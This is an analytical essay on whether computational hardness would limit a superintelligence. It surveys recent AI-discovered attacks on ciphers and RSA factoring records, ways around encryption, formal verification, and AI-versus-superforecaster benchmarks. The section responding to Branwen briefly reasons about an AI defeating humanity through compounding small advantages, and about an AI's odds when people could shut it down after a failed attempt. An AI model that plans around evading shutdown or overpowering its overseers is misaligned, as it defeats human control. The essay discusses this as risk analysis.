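Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, argues in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (April 2026) that computational hardness would limit a superintelligence. He complains that arguments about superintelligence rely on the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition, so nobody can prove anything about what an intelligent system could do. Hardness does have a definition, he argues, and hardness results apply to every possible program, however intelligent. Hard problems are common in ordinary life, so he expects them to constrain an AI much as they constrain people. He also suggests deliberately using hard problems to build further obstacles, as cryptographers do.

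Branwen's essay replies to older versions of this argument, particularly one by the writer Ramez Naam, and breaks the argument into steps. The steps are that most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, that such tasks are solvable only at small sizes, that the most intelligent agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, and that this will bring only slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run. Branwen thinks nearly every step is doubtful or false.

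The evidence against the first step is strong. Besides the 20-million-variable formula, Branwen cites an exact shortest tour through 85,900 cities and, by 2007, a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. An agent may also be able to change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can do the job if someone paints lines on the floor.

But near-perfect approximations also leave little room for improvement. A superintelligence could shorten that world tour by at most 0.0474%. Existing programs are already close to optimal on tasks like this, which supports part of Adams's conclusion, though for a different reason. Fortnow similarly observes that outside codebreaking, it is getting hard to name practical problems for which people still need P = NP.

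Branwen next objects that complexity theory ignores constant factors such as hardware speed. How much this matters depends on the problem. A machine a million times faster can handle an input a thousand times larger if the task takes n² steps, but only about 20 more variables if the only method is to try all 2^n settings. Adams is right about problems that require this exhaustive search, and Branwen is right about most others.

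Branwen's best argument is the one about rewards. In competition, a small advantage can decide the outcome, and repeated small advantages compound. A player who wins 55% of games will win a 101-game match about 84% of the time and a 1,001-game match 99.9% of the time. Branwen also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. The compounding argument assumes many rounds and survivable losses. An AI that expected people to shut it down after one failed attempt would benefit much less from a 55% chance of success.

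Adams's argument works best for problems designed so that almost every instance is hard and a nearly correct answer is useless. Ciphers aim for this property. A key with 1% of its bits wrong won't decrypt a file, whereas a delivery route 1% longer than the best one is still good. The property is a stronger requirement than P ≠ NP, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy on average. Adams admits to having no general way of applying cryptography's approach to AI safety. A defender can make reading a file depend on solving a hard problem, but it is difficult to see how anyone could do the same for persuading a guard to open a door.

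## Codebreaking and computer intrusion: the record of attacks

Ciphers are designed to put a hard limit on what attackers can do. The one-time pad provably does this, but nearly all other ciphers rely on an unproven assumption that breaking them takes an infeasible amount of computation. Some older keys are short enough for today's computers to break.

### One unbreakable cipher, and all the others

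No amount of intelligence can break the one-time pad if people use it correctly. The sender and receiver share a key made of random numbers from 0 to 25, one for each letter of the message. The sender shifts each letter forward by its number, returning to A after Z, and the receiver shifts it back.

Suppose the message is NORTH and the key is 4, 21, 9, 2, 16. The encrypted message is RJAVX. But the key 25, 21, 6, 2, 16 would turn SOUTH into RJAVX too, and every other five-letter word has exactly one key that gives the same result. Since all keys are equally likely, someone who intercepts RJAVX learns nothing about the message except its length. In the notation of information theory, I(M;C) = 0, where M is the message and C is its encrypted form.

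Shannon proved this in the 1940s, and he also proved that any cipher this secure needs a key with at least as much entropy as the message. A gigabyte of compressed video therefore needs about a gigabyte of random key, which someone has to deliver secretly in advance. The security proof holds only if no part of the key is used twice. In the 1940s the Soviet Union violated this condition by printing some of its pads twice, and American codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages.

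Almost all modern encryption therefore reuses a short key, and the attacker's only obstacle is the computation needed to find it. Nobody has proved that this computation must be long, so the security of these ciphers rests on a conjectured bound.

The conjecture differs between the two main kinds of cipher. One kind, the symmetric cipher, uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The most widely used symmetric cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2001. It scrambles the data repeatedly, and its designers could make the scrambling as messy as they liked.

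A public-key cipher lets strangers communicate securely without first meeting to share a key. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes the first practical one available to the public, RSA, which dates from 1977 and relies on the difficulty of factoring. Such a cipher needs a mathematical problem that is easy to set but hard to solve without the private key. Mathematicians know only a few suitable problems, and the structure that makes them suitable also gives attackers something to study.

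Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength in bits. A cipher has n-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2^n operations, so each lost bit halves the attacker's work. A cipher can lose bits suddenly when someone finds a better attack. It can also become insecure without losing any bits, because computing gets cheaper. This happened to AES's predecessor, DES, which had 56-bit keys. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days by trying possible keys.

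### Claude's attacks in July

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two attacks that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found with little human help. Each cost about $100,000 in computing.

One attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for signatures that could resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find an attack that halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of operations needed for an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

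Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, and no deployed system uses the scheme. Doubling the key length would restore its security but remove much of the efficiency that made it attractive. The attack combined tools that specialists already knew and required no fundamentally new mathematics. The person supervising the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

The other attack was on a weakened form of AES. The full cipher with a 128-bit key scrambles the data in 10 rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin remains. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on the 7-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, but the full cipher is unaffected. Even the faster attack takes about 2^89 operations, and the owner of the key must first encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which would take about 10^15 years at a billion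 messages a second.

The model also attacked reduced versions of two other ciphers, with more dramatic improvements:

| Cipher | Version attacked | Earlier best attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Smallest key size | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times slower than the new one | About 2^89 operations |
| LEA, for low-power devices | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 operations | Under an hour on a desktop computer |
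| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | More than 2^90 decryptions | Practical to run |

None of these attacks affects a system in use. They are better evidence of how capable the attacker is than of how secure the ciphers are. Anthropic reports that language models a year earlier could not break even the most basic ciphers, so the long record of failed attacks on AES includes very few attempts by capable AI systems.

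The work on AES also shows how such a record can mislead. At first the model barely tried, because it had concluded that nobody could improve on the attacks against such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher had to tell it several times to look for something difficult and new. Human researchers may respond to a famous problem in the same way, and if they do, the problem can keep its reputation for hardness after people have stopped seriously trying to solve it.

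Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers a key. The AES attack requires too much computation to run, and two researchers spent nearly a month becoming confident in an idea that the model had developed in a week.

### Factoring records and older RSA keys

An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key. In February 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020), this took the equivalent of about 2,700 processor cores running for a year, spread over a few months and tens of thousands of machines.

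That record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, as Hall (2026) reports in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an RSA key of that size is about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key. On 19 September, Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896* that he had factored an 896-bit number with Claude. According to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, and Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics chips.

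The best method known for ordinary computers takes a time that grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where N is the number to factor. This is faster than exponential time in the number of digits but slower than polynomial time. The formula gives these estimates:

| Key length | Work compared with the 896-bit record | GPU-years at the same efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 0.15 | 4.5 |
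| 862 bits | 0.39 | 12 |
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 3.5 × 10^10 | 10^12 |

By this estimate, 10,000 graphics chips could factor a 1,024-bit key in about a month. The real requirement is probably higher, since the formula leaves out memory use and data transfer between machines. But a large organisation could now break keys of this length, which some old systems still use.

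The same 10,000 chips would need 100 million years to break the common 2,048-bit key. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, gives the same factor of 3.5 × 10^10 and describes the September records as faster engineering with no new mathematics. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also concludes that ordinary computers still cannot break 2,048-bit keys.

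Other work did improve the methods of attack. That month, *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) described an attack on "textbook" RSA, which omits the random padding that most systems add to messages. Some privacy services from Apple and Cloudflare are possible targets, and a government might be able to afford the computation, but the attack is not yet very practical.

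In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with human cryptographers, reduced the resources needed to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

RSA's long-term prospects are poor because a large enough quantum computer could break it using a fast factoring algorithm that Peter Shor found in 1994. According to *Is RSA broken?*, the largest number that anyone has factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware is 21. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* also describes today's machines as too small and error-prone to threaten RSA, but reports new results suggesting that the threat may arrive sooner than many scientists predicted.

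### Lattices: less confidence in one kind, more in another

Governments and companies are replacing RSA with post-quantum cryptography, ciphers and signatures designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Several of NIST's post-quantum standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. These standards use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes keys smaller and calculations faster than with unstructured lattices, but may also give an attacker more to exploit.

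On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a set of AI-discovered results on both kinds. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning a running time like n^(log n) for a problem of size n. This grows much more slowly than exponential time. Doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81 for an attack that took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps, and from 2^256 to 2^512 for one that took 2^n.

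The real algorithm needs much more computation than this simplified formula suggests. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers who saw the results two weeks early, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of NIST's two main lattice standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical, so this algorithm doesn't make any system in use today less secure.

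The result is asymptotic and applies as the structured components of a scheme grow. NIST's standards keep each component at size 256 and add more components to increase security, so the algorithm doesn't directly apply to them. However, CIRG expects improved versions soon, though it doesn't know whether they will ever make the standards easier to break. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and run in slightly less than exponential time.

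Unstructured lattices did better. Anthropic found no improved attack, quantum or otherwise, on the mainstream systems that use them, and some of its results strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security. Anthropic concluded that the results "lower our long-term confidence" in structured lattices (quoted in Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

A failed attack is more informative when the attackers report how hard they tried, because otherwise readers can't tell a cipher that withstood a month of work by a strong model from one that the model never seriously attacked. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to share what they attempted, which systems withstood attack, and how much effort went into each attempt.

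### The undisclosed weaknesses

Two days later, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued a joint statement with two other government bodies. American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use. The officials judged that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to Matishak and Martin, it warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Upgrading a cipher can't protect copies that someone has already recorded, so a message that must stay secret until 2040 needs a cipher that will still be secure then.

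On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this assurance seems to concern the published lattice research and not the private disclosures.

The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published on 5 December was clearer on this point. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company found mathematical flaws that had always been present in some of the cryptographic methods the internet relies on. The flaws don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name an algorithm, describe a method or give the size of the improvement.

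Johnson (2026), writing the next day in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reads the statement as strong evidence that no general collapse of encryption is imminent. This seems reasonable, but the companies seem to take the matter seriously. They had planned to finish replacing their older encryption several years from now, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

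The government's timetable is slower. In June, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) gave federal agencies instructions for carrying out an executive order on the transition. The order's deadlines for the most important systems are 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures, with everything else to follow by 2035. NIST now wants to revise its projections for how long the older standards will remain adequate. Eight large technology companies, listed in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), have also urged everyone to move as soon as possible.

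The disclosures show that at least one widely trusted conjecture about a cipher in use was wrong to some degree, but not whether the cipher lost a few bits of security or most of them.

### Whether to keep looking

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that this kind of research should continue without slowing down, though researchers should be careful about how they disclose their results (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She writes that people should trust a cipher because it has withstood determined attacks, and that AI makes the attacks more thorough. In her view, slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, because no government or small group of companies can keep a mathematical discovery to itself.

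Goldwasser also hopes that AI will help find fundamental limits on what it takes to break a cipher. A proof would turn a conjectured limit into a hard one. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in wider use of cryptography, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

Her case is strongest for schemes like HAWK, where an attack found before deployment does the public no harm. When a weakness is found in a cipher already in use, attackers may exploit it before the cipher is replaced. An AI system may find a weakness in days, while even a company with every reason to hurry needs months to upgrade its own systems. Soghoian adds that a rushed transition can itself take important systems offline.

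But a pause would leave the weakness in place. Soghoian notes that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, although the NSA has employed large numbers of mathematicians ever since. The public record of failed attacks has therefore always left out the work of some of the best-funded attackers. A cipher with no published attack may already be weak, and open research is one of the few ways for everyone else to find out. Goldwasser seems right, as long as the companies can also keep the models and their findings from being stolen.

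### Ways around a cipher

An intruder rarely has to break a cipher. Encryption protects data while it is stored or travelling, but somebody has to decrypt it to use it. An intruder who controls the recipient's computer can read whatever the recipient reads, however strong the key is.

One way around a sound cipher is to exploit flaws in software. Before Mythos Preview found mathematical weaknesses, it had found mistakes in how several major cryptographic libraries implemented sound algorithms. It also found exploitable flaws in almost every other piece of software that Anthropic gave it. The best-known mistake in a cryptographic library is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that became public in 2014, when OpenSSL was the most popular encryption library. OpenSSL's ciphers were sound, but Soghoian recalls that the bug let attackers read passwords and secret keys directly from a server's memory.

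Using stolen credentials is simpler still, because the system decrypts an account's files for anyone who enters the right password, as it was designed to. The thief may have bought the password, guessed it, or asked for it while pretending to be technical support. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) cites IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches.

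A large number of employees helps an intruder. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of giving a password to a convincing stranger. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. An attacker who needs only one account will probably get in, even though almost every employee behaves correctly.

Unbreakable ciphers would still prevent a lot of harm, even though attackers could work around them. A workaround usually gives access to one organisation or one product at a time, and it requires actions that the victim might notice. By contrast, an attacker who could break a common cipher could silently read years of recorded messages from many targets, and one who could forge signatures could make malicious software look like a genuine update on every computer that trusted the signature.

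### Software without certain flaws

Defenders can set limits on intrusion too, at least in places. Ordinary testing runs a program on some inputs and looks for failures. A program that reads 100 bytes has about 10^241 possible inputs, so testing covers almost none of them, and a more intelligent attacker may find a failure the testers missed. Formal verification can cover all of them. Someone writes a mathematical statement of what the program must never do and a proof that it never does it, and a simple checking program can verify the proof step by step.

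If a program has been correctly proved never to behave in a certain way, no input can make it do so, and an attacker's intelligence doesn't help. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs, because each one concerns a particular program, which a programmer can rewrite if it is too complicated to prove safe.

The obstacle to formal verification used to be the amount of expert labor it required. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took experts about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. Anthropic described the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

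One of the libraries is for RISC-V chips, a type of processor with an open design. The proof covers single-threaded test programs (ones that do one thing at a time) built from the library, and guarantees that they cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Heartbleed was a memory error, and attackers often use such errors to take over programs.

The guarantee is also narrow, and an attacker could exploit any case that falls outside its conditions. The library might behave differently with larger inputs, in a program that runs several tasks at once, or inside an application that uses it in ways the test programs do not. A program without memory errors can still send a secret to the wrong person if nobody wrote a statement forbidding it. The proof also covers only a mathematical model of the computer. In 2018 researchers showed that many common processors could leak secrets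 through small timing differences even when running correct programs, an effect that most such models left out.

Faults in the proof checker or in the tools that translate source code for the chip would also matter, although the checker and tools are much smaller targets than all the software that depends on them. A larger problem is that a typical computer runs thousands of components, and an attacker who can't get through the verified ones will try the others. Even if a bank verified every program it owned, an attacker could still get passwords from its employees.

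Even so, formal verification changes who benefits from better AI, because a proof permanently rules out a whole class of bugs in the version of the program it covers, whereas finding a bug helps an attacker only until someone fixes it. If proofs keep getting easier to write, attackers could have fewer software flaws to exploit as AI improves. For this to happen, defenders would have to verify new code as fast as they write it and also replace their old systems, which has always been slower.

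### How much of a break each cipher could absorb

The one-time pad's secrecy is mathematically proven, so the only risks are in how people make, deliver and store the keys.

How large a discovery would have to be to threaten other ciphers depends partly on their key length. If someone found an attack on full AES that halved its effective key length, as the July attack did to HAWK, breaking a 256-bit key would still take 2^128 operations, and present-day computers would need far more energy for that than anyone could supply. Breaking a 128-bit key would take 2^64 operations, which a thousand machines could complete in about seven months if each tested a billion keys a second.

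Nothing published comes close to such an attack on the full cipher. The July attack reached only seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 and is impractical even against those seven. AES with a 256-bit key therefore has the firmest of the conjectured bounds, and would become breakable only after several separate surprises or one enormous one.

Public-key ciphers deserve less confidence. Longer keys protect against an attack that remains exponential, because they multiply the attacker's work while adding little to the defender's. They protect much less against an attack that needs only slightly more computation as keys grow, such as Shor's algorithm for factoring. Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices is a step toward such an attack, though an impractical one, and the undisclosed weaknesses show that AI can find flaws in cryptography already in use. It would be unwise to assume that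 any particular public-key scheme will withstand a superintelligence.

RSA keys of 1,024 bits no longer limit attackers. More hardware and better software removed that limit without superintelligence, and the keys' owners had years of warning.

For the rest, CIRG advises against depending on a single conjecture. It recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them, and systems that let their owners replace a scheme quickly. If two schemes each had a 10% chance of failing within a decade, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The real chance is probably higher, because an AI system good enough at mathematics to break one scheme would have a better than average chance of breaking the other.

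## Forecasting political and social events: accuracy measured against its limits

Political forecasts are harder to judge than attempts to break a code, which have clearly worked when the message turns into readable text. If someone gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the forecast may still have been the best anyone could have made. Telling skill from luck takes many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

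### The Brier score

The usual scoring rule for forecasts is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Suppose that, given everything the forecaster could know, the event has a probability of q. The forecaster's average score is then

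q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The reducible error, (p − q)², is zero when the forecast equals q. The *irreducible error*, q(1 − q), remains however good the forecaster is. If q is 0.7, the best possible average is 0.21. A forecaster who says 80% averages 0.22, and one who says 50% averages 0.25.

The irreducible error depends on what information is available. Suppose half of all elections are safe, so that the favourite wins 90% of the time, and the other half are toss-ups. Someone who can't tell the two kinds apart should say 70% every time, and will have an average error of 0.21. Someone who can tell them apart will say 90% or 50%, and will have an average error of 0.17. Better information lowers the minimum error even though the elections are just as random.

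Small differences in skill are very hard to detect. If one forecaster is perfect, saying 70% whenever q is 0.7, and another is always off by 10 percentage points, their average scores differ by only 0.01. It takes about 340 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If the weaker forecaster is off by 5 points, it takes more than 1,300.

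### Are people already near the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained people are. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that machines leave people far behind mainly where speed matters, as in chess. Most work doesn't need fast calculation, and in forecasting they expect the randomness of events to cause nearly all the error that remains. They therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. (They make the same prediction about persuasion.)

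They admit that the prediction is a little vague, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time.

The AI Futures Project, a group of researchers who expect very fast AI progress, accepts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that some error is irreducible, but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level, since evolution did not select humans for accurate forecasting. The group adds that an observer might have put the limit at the level of professional pundits in 1980, individual *superforecasters* (the people with exceptional records whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified) in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. Still, it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that forecasting may not have much room left to improve.

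The argument from evolution is weaker than it seems, because people can reach the limit of a task they didn't evolve to do. Attentive adults play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example. If politics is random enough, human forecasters could also be close to the limit. The history of forecasting is better evidence, because each advance removed errors that earlier observers might have called irreducible.

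*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply from 2026, uses the example of predicting protein shapes. Human accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a good reason to doubt that a plateau in accuracy is a hard limit, but proteins are a poor guide to elections. A given protein usually folds into much the same shape each time, so randomness did little to limit the forecasts.

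### AI against the best human forecasters

The first claims that AI had caught up with expert human forecasters were hard to assess. *AIA Forecaster (2025)* reported a system whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of 11 analyses, concluded that nobody had tested such claims rigorously enough to rule out leakage or noise. Leakage happens when researchers test a system on past events and its web search finds an article written after the outcome. In one evaluation in the review, an AI scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters, on questions that had already resolved.

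ForecastBench, a continuously updated test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids this problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. According to Epoch AI, the test's *dataset questions* are generated automatically from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts, and its *market questions* come from prediction markets and similar platforms.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a model released in October 2024 had a Brier score of 0.117, and a year later another scored 0.102. Superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017, or about a year of progress. The institute extrapolated that AI would match them in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

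In July 2026, a few months earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information on each question, combines forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the measured one would occur by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so the evidence that they have caught up is weaker.

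On a preliminary leaderboard, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. AI has an advantage on these questions because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data. The market questions are more interesting because they often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that superforecasters still led on them in April, by 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where higher is better. By July, Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median forecast.

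The main weakness of this comparison is that the human forecasts date from 2024. The latest models and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring improving AI systems against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

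#### Copying the market

Forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions also receive the current market price and can copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether anyone did better than copying. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Their scores may be nearly tied partly because both stayed close to the same price.

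*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price (2026)* reaches a similar conclusion about AI over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, but finds that superforecasters added about ten times as much information as the models. The superforecaster result comes from only one round, so it needs repeating.

A market price combines what many traders know, and they have a strong incentive to improve it, since even a small predictive edge can compound into a large profit. But the price reflects only what current traders know, so it isn't an upper limit on forecasting accuracy. If an AI that knew more traded on its forecast, its bets would move the price towards that forecast and hide its advantage.

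#### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more direct contest between people and AI. From January to April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus then combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

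The scores use the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. A score of −20 means, roughly, that the Pros gave the actual outcome 1.2 times the probability that the bots did.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
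| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

For the spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so one team could be noticeably better than the other even though their scores were nearly tied.

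Four of the ten individual Pros also finished above every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, presumably because the weak ones made the combined forecast worse.

Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition for people and AI systems. One came third in the spring, and an AI won for the first time in the summer, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. With many entrants and few questions, winning usually takes luck as well as skill.

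#### Level, but not yet ahead

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since the bots have drawn level with people but not meaningfully outperformed them. The bots' scores should now level off if people are near the limit, and otherwise the bots should pull ahead. The change between spring and summer was too small and too uncertain to favour either possibility, and a small lead may take hundreds or thousands of questions to detect.

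de Neufville gives a reason to expect them to pull ahead. He is a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, and a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people. He now thinks that he overrated human judgement, which people often use in place of analysis they have no time to do. An AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Yet current systems still fail to open some web pages, misapply probability and are sometimes overconfident.

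This seems the best evidence against the claim that people are near the limit. If a system with such obvious faults ties with the best human forecasters, fixing those faults should put it ahead, unless they barely reduce its accuracy.

All these contests concern ordinary questions about what will happen. In July, the writer Scott Alexander estimated in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best AI would match the top professionals in about six months. By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he considered AI at least as good as them on ordinary questions. But a planner mostly needs conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular action. The Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

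Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose the economy tends to be worse after the opposition wins an election. This may be because a bad economy helps the opposition win, in which case keeping the opposition out would not help the economy.

### Looking for the limit itself

Comparing people with AI can't locate the limit, because both may be far from it. A few researchers have tried to measure it directly.

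The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a long-running study of American children born around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether a parent had lost a job. To build their models, they could use the outcomes for only half of the families.

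The organisers measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well. The teams used very different methods, but they tended to be wrong about the same families.

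*Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) used far more data to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread, including the posts' content, details about the users and how the users' earlier posts had done. The best models explained less than half of the variation, and most of what they explained came from the users' past success.

They then simulated posts spreading through a similar network, where they could control how much the forecaster knew. Much better predictions were possible only when the posts were all equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. Even slight differences between posts, or slight uncertainty about their appeal, substantially reduced the achievable accuracy. The researchers concluded that the realistic limit was not far above what their models had achieved.

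This is a stronger argument than the Fragile Families result, because the simulation shows how a limit could arise even with enormous amounts of data. It still depends on how closely the simulation resembles Twitter, and it concerns forecasts made before anyone has shared the post. Someone who watches the first hour of sharing can forecast better, and someone promoting a post can keep watching and adjusting.

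#### Why a plateau does not prove a ceiling

If 160 teams forecast the elections in the earlier example, which are either safe or toss-ups, using data that do not show which kind each one is, every competent team will get a Brier score of about 0.21. Another thousand teams would do no better, because that is the limit of the data. A pollster who could identify the safe elections would still lower the average to 0.17.

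The Fragile Families teams were in a similar position. They had about 2,100 families to learn from and roughly six times as many variables as families, which makes it easy to mistake coincidences for patterns. Their data also stopped at age nine, so if a parent fell seriously ill when the child was twelve, no method could have found that in the survey. The result is decent evidence about what anyone could predict from this survey, but weak evidence about what someone with medical, school and bank records could predict.

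Accuracy may plateau before forecasters reach the limit of what can be predicted from the data. Weather forecasters had used the same decades of records for years before neural networks extracted more information from them.

Agreement between different kinds of experts has the same weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists among 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. This may have been because both were near the limit, or because both could read much the same public information. The 38 questions are also too few to reveal a modest difference between the groups.

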